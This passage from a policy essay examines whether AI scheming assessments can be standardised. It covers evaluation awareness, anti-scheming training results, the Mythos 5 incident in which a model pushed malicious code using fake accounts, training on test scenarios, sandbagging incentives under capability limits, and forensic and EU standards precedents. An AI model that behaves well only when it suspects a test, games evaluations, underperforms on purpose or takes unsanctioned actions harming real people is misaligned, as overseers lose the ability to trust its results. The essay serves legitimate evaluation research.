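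They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of written principles and reason about them before acting. The main principle forbade covert actions and strategic deception. To test whether the training carried over to new situations, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built separately from the training material.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training | Reduction |
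|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions in 26 evaluations | o3 | 13% | 0.4% | about 32-fold |
| Covert actions in 26 evaluations | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in conversations resembling real use | not stated | 31.4% | 14.2% | about 2-fold |

OpenAI warns against comparing the last row directly with the others, because the method was different. It also says it doesn't fully understand why the improvement in that row was so much smaller. One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests.

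The researchers examined this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added them. The models also noticed tests more often as the anti-scheming training went on, which may explain part of the fall in covert actions.

A simple equation shows how large this effect can be. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test:

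measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model never sabotages a run it recognises as a test, but sabotages 10% of all other runs. If it recognises 20% of the test runs, testers will measure a sabotage rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of them, testers will measure 0.5%. The measured rate would fall sixteenfold, but customers whose work the successor takes for real would still face a 10% rate.

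Awareness alone could explain o3's result only if the share of runs in which the model didn't recognise the test fell about 32-fold, for example from 80% to 2.5%. That would be a very large change, and the halving of deception in ordinary conversations also suggests that the training did some good. But the two headline percentages don't show how much good it did. OpenAI similarly says that training may either remove scheming or teach a model to conceal it, and that both outcomes look the same from the outside.

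### Evaluation awareness in late 2026

Models are now far more likely to raise the possibility that they are being tested than when Apollo first noticed this behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the first model to do this unprompted, did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. The highest rate Apollo had found by May 2026 was in Meta's Muse Spark.

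On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The post concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

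If Mythos 5.2 behaved well whenever it considered that it might be in a test, only 120 of 3,000 clean runs would be informative, and the 3/n bound would be 2.5%. This is a pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that possibility, reject it and carry on as usual. Agents also need some suspicion in ordinary work, for example to question whether a strange email is genuine.

Anthropic used a stricter measure on the same model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (LessWrong user cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos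 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 96% figure counts thoughts about tests and the 43% figure counts choices connected to them, so the two don't conflict. But a customer's trust in the test results could depend heavily on which figure they saw. Cheema also points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. It may have made the 43% of transcripts look better, worse, or some of each.

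OpenAI's newest models raise similar doubts. The company's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated. In some tests, monitors that read the model's reasoning were also less able to catch misbehavior. Scorers often use this reasoning to distinguish deliberate acts from mistakes, so a low score is less reliable when the reasoning is less informative.

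OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), shows why the distinction matters. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Under the 2025 definition, such an omission is a covert action if it is deliberate and only bad reporting otherwise. Two laboratories could therefore agree on every omission but report different rates of covert action because they disagreed about which omissions were deliberate.

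Developers probably can't solve the problem by leaving scheming out of training. OpenAI found that reasoning about being in a test increased in o3 and newer models during training meant only to make them more capable.

Apollo usually reports its conclusions as comparisons. In July 2026, it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models. Comparing models on the same test cancels out flaws that affect them all equally, such as a clumsy scenario, but the comparison can still mislead if the new model recognises more of the tests as tests than the older ones do. Apollo sometimes gives no verdict, as in February 2026, when it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

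### Awareness can push a score in either direction

Research by the AI company Goodfire and the UK institute found evidence that some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, behave better when they know they are in a test. According to ram bharadwaj, who summarised the work on the Alignment Forum, newer models more often mention that they may be in a test, and this inflates their measured safety.

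OpenAI found the opposite in its own agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in comparable real work. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the evaluations than in real use.

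The proposed explanation is that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than its knowledge that it is being tested. Telling the agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Stating the test's purpose correctly or incorrectly changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The largest gaps also occurred in the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent that finds a folder marked "restricted" might open it if it thinks the testers are measuring persistence, but leave it alone if it thinks they are measuring caution.

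The two results are compatible, because the models and tasks differ and a chatbot can usually infer the purpose of a question about weapons. Together, they mean a standards committee couldn't tell laboratories to add a fixed safety margin for evaluation awareness, since the correction might go in the wrong direction.

They also make it harder to present a poor result as good news. A developer could cite Hsu and Arnesen to argue that its model will do better with real customers than it did in the test. Supporting that argument requires figures from real use, which outsiders rarely have.

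### What a model says and what it does

In a July 2026 test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no harm resulted.

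Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and compared what the model did during the task with what it said when asked about the task's limits. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The pattern was strongest in Mythos 5, but models from other developers behaved similarly.

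This weakens any assessment that relies on questioning. A laboratory could ask a model whether it would sabotage a replacement, get the right answer 200 times, and learn mainly that the model can recognise wrongdoing when someone points to it. A standard should not accept such answers in place of observed behaviour.

Developers commonly excuse a model's misbehaviour in a test by saying that its reasoning had correctly concluded that nobody involved was real. The investigation also weakens this excuse, because in July the model's reasoning reached that conclusion and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

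When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour deserves less weight than its bad behaviour. If it refrains from an attack because of that suspicion, the test shows only how it behaves when it suspects a test. But a model that attacks because it wrongly believes its victims are imaginary could make the same mistake in deployment. The difference in weight is justified, though it may seem unfair to developers, because a false alarm leads to more investigation, while a missed failure can reach customers.

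Newer Claude models behaved better in this scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the test. Both had studied the same incident and many of the same models. If they can't settle the question, an ordinary auditor with a checklist is unlikely to.

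### When a test becomes a target

A test also loses its value when developers train a model to pass it. Kutasov and colleagues measured this with three fictional scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. They then trained copies of it on different kinds of data. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

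| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI discussing its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

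The last two models do equally well on the three scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit covering many other situations, and training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in that audit. The model trained on advice did best overall, although its training data looked nothing like the test.

Something similar had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail rate alone would have given a customer no reason to prefer Opus.

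Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, had warned in 2023 that companies might equate passing a behavioural test with safety. The experiment shows how that could happen even when everyone acts in good faith, since a team that finds a failure naturally tries to train it away.

A standard that printed the office scenario would add to the temptation to train on it. Even a developer that didn't want to might do so by accident, because models learn from text on the internet. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training finished before Anthropic had published the blackmail scenario, to be sure that the models hadn't read about it. Nobody could take this precaution with a test that had been in a published standard for five years.

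Apollo's research suggests that the problem is more general. In July 2026, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more likely to do whatever they predict their grader will reward. Such a model could do well on a scenario it had never seen, if it predicted correctly.

### The dispute over perplexity

A recent argument about measuring ability concerned the same weakness. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that anyone wanting to pass a limit first prove they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

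Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

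This measurement suits ISO 5725 far better than any scheming assessment does. It is a number on a continuous scale, and two laboratories with the same model and the same text should get almost the same result. A committee would have to specify the text and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens, but it could do both in a few pages.

On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought the measure was easy to game and likely to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection makes sense because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company close to the limit could therefore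 keep making its model more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

A limit on ability also reverses the usual incentive, because a developer would want a mediocre score instead of a good one, and underperforming is generally easier than excelling. Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures, or for tracking progress when nothing depends on the result. It would become less informative once permission to build a model depended on it, and a scheming assessment with a legal pass mark would have the same problem.

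### Making the scenario more realistic

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a tool, built on Anthropic's open-source testing framework Petri, that simulates a coding agent inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often with this tool than with Petri alone.

The institute then tested whether models grew suspicious because of the simulated surroundings or because of the task itself. It took summaries of real coding tasks from its own staff's use of Claude and ran them through the simulator. When asked, models could not reliably tell these runs from the real ones, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But the models could still reliably tell the alignment tests from ordinary work, so they were recognizing the tests by the task itself.

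This part of the problem may be very hard to remove. A test for sabotage needs a situation in which sabotage would matter, and such situations are rare in ordinary work. If testers make the opportunity less obvious, the model may not notice it, and a clean result is then little evidence that the model would not commit sabotage.

The institute used the simulator to test Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 for sabotage of safety research, and it found none. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused some of the research tasks. An open refusal isn't scheming, but it leaves fewer runs in which the model had a chance to scheme, so counting refusals as passes makes the results look more reassuring than they should. The institute adds that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success.

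Anthropic has developed a measure of realism, the "realism win rate", which shows how hard it is to distinguish the transcripts of its audits from real use. It has used this to study whether giving the auditor real resources from deployment makes the audits more convincing. A laboratory could report a similar figure next to the sabotage rate to show how realistic the test was.

### Held-out tests and measures of awareness

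Keeping some tests away from the developers has worked better. Anthropic's separate audit showed that training on the three scenarios had fixed little else, and the 2025 study was more convincing because different people had built the test environments. But this protection weakens once a developer sees the result of a held-out test and changes its training in response, because the test then influences the model even if nobody trains on its scenarios.

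Needham and colleagues have also proposed reporting evaluation awareness as a separate measure, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The figures for Mythos 5.2 show that developers and institutes have taken up the idea, but also that a single rate of awareness isn't enough. Cheema would judge a model by its "evaluation invariance", meaning how far its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that recognised every test would cause testers no trouble if it behaved the same everywhere.

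Researchers have so far estimated invariance in two ways. The 2025 study changed the model's written reasoning and watched for changes in behaviour. This method depends on people being able to read the reasoning and on the reasoning actually guiding what the model does. Hsu and Arnesen compared behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has started to track the gap. The comparison is more direct, but only the developer has the records of real use, and it has to find real decisions that resemble the ones in the test. Serious sabotage should be rare in those records, so the comparison works best for everyday lapses such as ignoring a warning.

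OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, simulations of deployment, and monitoring during training and deployment. It discusses what each method can reveal and where each falls short. Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons, but they may fail together if they all depend on reading the model's reasoning.

Outsiders are starting to check whether OpenAI's tests work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week project, beginning in early December 2026, to study how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed scoring. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their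 own alignment or control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs inside the company, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.

Neither project has published results. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the pilot, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and facilities, keeps editorial control, and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

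### Which parts could be standardised today

A committee could start by defining terms. "Evaluation awareness" needs at least three definitions, one for a model mentioning that it may be in a test, one for concluding that it is, and one for acting differently because of that conclusion. "Covert action" needs a rule for deciding when an omission is deliberate. With these definitions, readers could tell at once that the 96% and 43% figures measure different things.

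A standard could also specify how to report a scheming assessment. The report would describe the model's goal, how strongly the instructions emphasized it, the opportunity to scheme, and the scoring rule. It would list refusals separately from runs in which the model did the task without scheming. The developer would have to state whether it had trained the model on similar scenarios and, if so, add results from tests unlike those scenarios.

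A simple experiment on test awareness is also ready for wider use. The laboratory would run each scenario in three versions: unchanged, with a correct note about what the test measures, and with an incorrect one. If the sabotage rates were 2%, 0% and 11% (invented figures), the score would depend heavily on what the model believed the testers wanted. If all three were close to 2%, readers could have somewhat more confidence in the score. An assessor would not need to decide whether the model is scheming to check that the laboratory ran all three versions. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for providers to minimise deception during evaluations, and they could use this experiment to look for one cause of misleading results.

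The assessors' working conditions are another good candidate for standardization, because they don't depend on the science. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, and Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A consensus standard could require every outside assessment to state who chose the assessors, what access they had and who could remove material from the report.

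The published standard should not include the wording of the scenarios. A committee could describe the kinds of situation a test has to cover and leave an independent body to write the scenarios, keep them secret and replace them regularly. That body would also have to show that each new set is about as difficult as the last, or a developer's score could improve only because the scenarios had become easier.

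## What happens to provisional text once it is published

A committee chooses a document's wording and label, but not who uses it or for what. Suppose SC 42 publishes an informative annex on scheming assessments, marks it as provisional, and keeps the test scenarios secret. Supporters of early guidance expect companies to treat the annex as advice and the committee to correct it as the science improves. People who would rather wait expect customers, auditors and legislators to make it a requirement, and doubt that corrections will arrive in time.

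### How advice becomes a duty

A contract is the simplest way to make an informative annex binding. A hospital that buys an AI system can require its supplier to follow the annex, and a supplier that skips the annex's test then breaks the contract. The annex remains informative for everybody else.

A certification firm can also write its own checklist that makes every "should" in a published text a condition for its certificate. Scientific journals did much the same when they made MIAME's reporting rules for gene experiments compulsory.

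Courts can also give provisional text legal weight. If a coding agent damages a customer's software, the customer's lawyer can ask why the developer didn't run a published test. American courts generally accept industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, although following one doesn't prove that a company was careful. A judge may give an informative annex less weight than a requirement, but the lawyer can still cite it.

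Legislators can name a standard in a statute or use general wording that leads to one. Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. If the annex were the only international text on scheming assessments, a provider that ignored it would probably have to explain why. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards as a practitioner, describes a similar case in medical devices, where harmonised standards were late and the sector turned to "state-of-the-art" standards instead.

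None of these routes gives an annex the legal strength of a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity puts the burden of disproving conformity on public authorities. But a company that needs the hospital's business may feel just as bound by the contract.

### California's SB 53 and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't name a particular standard or require anyone to adopt one.

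However, developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that writes "we test every model according to the annex" therefore makes the annex binding on itself. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because writing "we take the annex into account" commits them to very little.

Definitions can gain force too. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that critical safety incidents under the state laws include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. A developer has to decide whether an event meets that description, and a published definition of scheming would be a convenient guide, even if its drafters never intended it for legal use.

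Three bills before Congress would create further routes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test or verify models | Safety standards | How provisional text could gain force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set by the government | The government could adopt the text or borrow from it. |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release | Verifiers could use the text as their criteria. |
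| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards | Verifiers could use it, with less federal direction. |

The last column is an inference from how the bills work. The inference is most plausible for the SAFE AI Act, because a 1995 law already requires US agencies to use private consensus standards where practical. None of the three bills has passed, and none would override stronger state laws, so California's rule would stay in force even if all three passed.

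Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But scheming may produce no visible outcome for years, and until it does, a verifier could find it easier to defend a test from an ISO/IEC document than one it designed itself.

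Auditors may need criteria well before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on superintelligence has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect, so the first auditors will have to work with whatever texts exist.

### The bloodstain standards

Forensic science is the closest precedent, because American courts have had to decide how far to trust standards for methods of doubtful validity. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to admit scientific evidence only if it is reliable. It listed proper validation, a known error rate, and standards controlling how experts use a technique among the signs of reliability. A forensic laboratory could therefore strengthen its evidence in court by citing a standard.

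In 2009 the National Research Council warned that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials without meaningful validation. It recommended an independent body to establish and enforce best practice. The United States instead created the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which helps develop standards and encourages laboratories to adopt them. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences later set up a standards board, the ASB, which develops some of OSAC's drafts further and publishes them.

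*Vacuous standards* (Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan, 2020) examines two ASB standards on bloodstain pattern analysis. Analysts try to work out, for example, where blood came from, or whether it dripped from a wound or flew off a knife. The paper calls a standard vacuous if it has few or vague requirements, takes little effort to meet, and would not lead to valid results even if a laboratory met it.

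One of the two standards, on quality assurance, required laboratories only to have a series of written procedures and let them decide almost all of the content. The other, on validation, called for laboratories to validate a procedure before use, but it immediately allowed exceptions and didn't specify what a validation study had to show. A laboratory could conform to this standard and then claim in court that it had validated its method.

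Morrison and colleagues concluded that having no standard is better than having a vacuous one. They feared that a court might see that a standard existed and inquire no further. They proposed eight requirements for any standard on validating forensic methods. The second column below applies these requirements to scheming assessments.

| Requirement for a forensic method | Equivalent for a scheming assessment |
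|---|---|
| Validate the method before using it for evidence. | Validate the test before using it to justify a release. |
| Validate the whole method, not just its parts. | Check the scenarios, scoring and final verdict together. |
| Use test data that reflect the conditions of the case. | Use models and tasks like those in real use. |
| Run enough trials to support the claimed performance. | Use enough faulty and clean models to estimate both error rates. |
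| If results depend on the practitioner, validate that person's work. | Validate the audit team as well as the test. |
| If they depend only on following a protocol, check that the practitioner can follow it. | Give laboratory staff a competency test. |
| Hide the right answers, and their proportions, from the practitioner. | Don't tell testers which models are faulty, or how many. |
| Set the pass criteria in advance and keep them from the practitioner. | Fix the required catch and false alarm rates before the study, and hide them from the testers. |

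Their example for the fourth requirement is a method that wrongly reports a match in 100 of 1,000 trials. A laboratory could reasonably claim a false alarm rate of about 10% from that result, but not from one error in ten trials, because the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 12% in the first case and less than 1% to about 45% in the second. AuditBench, the benchmark of models with planted behaviours, would fall short of the seventh requirement because its AI auditor is told that every model has one.

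### The reply from the standards side

In a 2021 reply defending the process, Mohammed and colleagues described how the ASB develops standards and argued that consensus produces "more robust, useful, and perhaps even more scientifically advanced standards". Morrison, Neumann, Geoghegan and eight co-authors quote that passage in *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards* (2021) and call the argument backward. In their view, experts should agree on a method because it has performed well in tests, since agreement can't make a method valid.

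A careful process has some value, because objectors may notice a missing requirement. But a description of the process couldn't show that the two bloodstain standards were good enough. Morrison and colleagues admit they don't know whether the committees broke their own procedures or the procedures were at fault.

Some people also thought the critics should have complained only inside the two organisations. Morrison and colleagues answered that courts needed to know about the problem. The same disagreement could arise over a weak standard on scheming, because the experts who know its faults may have learned of them in a committee that keeps its drafts private.

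Neither paper names a case in which a judge admitted bloodstain evidence because of these standards, so the harm they describe is a prediction, though a plausible one. Morrison and colleagues quote a legal treatise in which Kaye and others say that some courts recognise empty standards while others are impressed by instructions such as "Evaluate the similarities, differences, and limitations."

An older case shows that courts can correct such mistakes. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Daubert* indirectly cited a standard for comparing voices by ear and from images of their sound. Morrison and colleagues consider the standard vacuous, because it looked detailed but was vague at the crucial steps. A federal court in Texas excluded the method in 2003, ten years after *Daubert*, and in the reported cases since then it has never survived a challenge under that ruling.

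### What forensic science changed

OSAC reorganised in 2020. AAFS's *Standards in the OSAC Registry* describes a new independent review in which outside experts examine proposed standards during development. OSAC also began listing its own proposed standards next to published ones. According to NIST, listing them helps fill the gap while a standards body finishes its work, and lets laboratories start on them early.

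OSAC publishes provisional text only after reviewers have examined its quality. Before publishing a procedure, even as an annex, a committee on alignment methods could likewise ask researchers who had no part in the draft to try it.

In August 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves US standards, heard an appeal against ASB 155, the Academy Standards Board's standard on minimum training for forensic document examiners. The appeal alleged that one interest had dominated the group behind the standard and that the board had done too little to achieve balance. The academy responded that ANSI had approved its membership categories and that members' professional credentials were irrelevant (ANSI, 2026). Anderson (2026) reports in *ASB – Decision of an ANSI Appeal* that ANSI reversed its approval of the standard.

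An objector can get a published standard overturned, but this one had already lost two appeals within the standards developer. The successful appeal was about balance and outreach, so someone who thought a scheming test didn't work might need a different kind of challenge, especially if the committee had followed every procedural rule.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers can test a bloodstain analyst on stains they made themselves, so they know the right answer. Nobody can test a method for detecting naturally arising scheming this way, because planted faults are only a substitute. If committees applied the forensic critics' rule strictly, they might have to wait a very long time before publishing any standard on scheming.

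An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, so the testers in a scheming study must not know the answers beforehand and must also find out whether the model recognised the test. No forensic validation needs that second step, because a bloodstain looks the same whether or not the analyst is taking a test.

In a criminal trial, a defence lawyer has a strong reason to attack a weak method, and a judge can exclude it. AI releases lack this safeguard, and usually no opponent has comparable access to the evidence beforehand. A vacuous AI standard could therefore go unchallenged for even longer than one for bloodstain analysis.

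Much of the dispute over AI concerns informative text, but the forensic standards also contained requirements. They are therefore a more relevant warning for people who want to require evidence without naming a method. A clause such as "the provider shall have a documented procedure for detecting scheming" would repeat the fault of the bloodstain standard on quality assurance. An empty procedure would be much less likely to satisfy the clause if it also required catch and false alarm rates from a blind study.

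One advantage of an informative annex is that it can include the warning "nobody has validated this test" next to the test. The warning would give a court or customer a reason to ask for more, but only if they read the annex rather than just hearing that a developer "followed ISO/IEC guidance".

### Three and a half years to the first European standard

The record of JTC 21, Europe's AI committee, suggests how fast a text could be corrected. The table draws on the Council of the EU, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert.

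| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards, with a deadline of April 2025. |
| Spring 2025 | The Commission issues a new request with a later deadline. |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures to speed up the work. |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286, on quality management. |
| July 2026 | They publish the standard. |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. |

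The first standard took 41 months from request to legal effect. CEN-CENELEC say that EN 18286:2026 is published and supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A standard on scheming assessments could take longer, because the committee would also need evidence that the test is valid.

Smith, writing while the standards were still late, blames the delays on the complexity of the task, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. He adds that the regulator was asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". More staff or shorter ballots can't solve that problem.

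Smith also shows that standards in other fields run late. Before standard EN 18031, makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties, and nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment. The revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and Smith suggests that AI may be harder to standardise than cement.

The cement case is most relevant to provisional text because the industry already had a standard and was trying to update it. A committee that publishes a scheming test and promises to revise it could get stuck in the same way, for instance if companies had already paid for tools and certificates based on the first edition.

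### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the committee could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

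The enquiry stayed open to all national members and stakeholders, but the measures weakened the effect of this outside scrutiny. A reviewer could report a serious fault and the standard could still be published without fixing it. That may be tolerable for a year or two if the fault is in a rule on keeping records. But if a reviewer reported that models recognise a scheming test, and the test was published anyway, companies would gain a legal advantage by passing a test that didn't work.

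The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated the development of Europe's AI standards more broadly. She questioned the Commission about its role in reviewing the process and results, about transparency, and about whether all interests could take part. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency. Openness matters more when a small group does the drafting, because outsiders have less chance to learn why the group rejected a stricter test.

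Late standards have also affected the law itself. In late 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Smith gives August 2027 as the original date for the last of these duties, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

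This is a real drawback of waiting, because people affected by hiring software or other high-risk systems get the law's protection later. If legislators make duties depend on standards, a company that dislikes the duties also has a reason to prolong the argument in committee. The postponement is less relevant to scheming in the most advanced models, because the EU used the Code of Practice there instead of waiting for a standard.

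### Tools for faster correction

ISO and IEC can update a text without starting again, for example through a maintenance agency. When Swaziland changed its name to Eswatini in 2018, the agency for country codes updated the entry without waiting for a new edition of the standard. An agency for scheming assessments could replace a scenario as soon as a developer had trained a model on it.

A database works better for many separate entries. For example, each entry could describe one known failure of a test, the models on which it occurred and the evidence. National bodies appoint people to a validation team, which considers changes one at a time, so the committee could add a failure without reopening the definitions or reporting rules.

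The new stability dates could also help. A committee that distrusts a method could choose a date only a year or two away. But these dates don't start until May 2027, so no AI committee has yet shown how it will use them. Even then, the committee would only have to make a decision by that date, and it could confirm a text that needs work.

JTC 21's October 2025 package includes neither a maintenance agency nor a database. It promises that work on the next version will start at once, but its other measures speed up the first edition and do little to speed up later corrections. The first European standard under the AI Act hardly needs either tool, because it covers quality management, which changes slowly. Both would be much more useful for maintaining a list of scenarios or known test failures.

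Europe is also trying to speed up ordinary standards. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets the formal vote at four weeks. From early 2027, a committee will be able to publish straight after a successful enquiry if it has considered all the comments and agreed on no technical changes. This rule is safer than the AI exception because it doesn't let a committee defer comments to the next edition.

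In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's current law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Its aims are faster work and better representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims can conflict, since a small company may need more time to read a draft.

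Even a fast committee can't correct a harmonised standard on its own, because the Commission cites a particular edition and a corrected one would need a new citation. EN 18286 took about four months from approval to legal effect. The Commission also reviews a text before citing it, and may be unwilling to cite one that an agency can change afterwards.

A committee could avoid this by dividing the material between the standard and the agency. The standard could require a laboratory to use a recently issued set of scenarios and report catch and false alarm rates, while the agency maintained the scenarios. The requirement would stay the same when the scenarios changed. However, a few people at the agency could make the test easier or harder without a vote by national bodies, so the standard would also need rules on who appoints them.

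### How to measure a standard's effects

If provisional text is an experiment, someone should check whether it worked. In her January 2026 report for NIST, Lane notes that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. She cites NIST's observation that few of SC 42's projects have focused on measurement and that none covers monitoring AI's effects on society.

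Her approach is to write down how a standard is supposed to achieve its goal, from the resources that go in to the results that come out, and to decide how to measure each step. For an annex on scheming assessments, this could look as follows (the entries are invented):

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time and the cost of test runs |
| Activities | Drafting, and trials in several laboratories |
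| Outputs | The published annex |
| Outcomes | How many developers test for scheming, and how many planted faults they catch |
| Goal | Less harm from models that work against their users |

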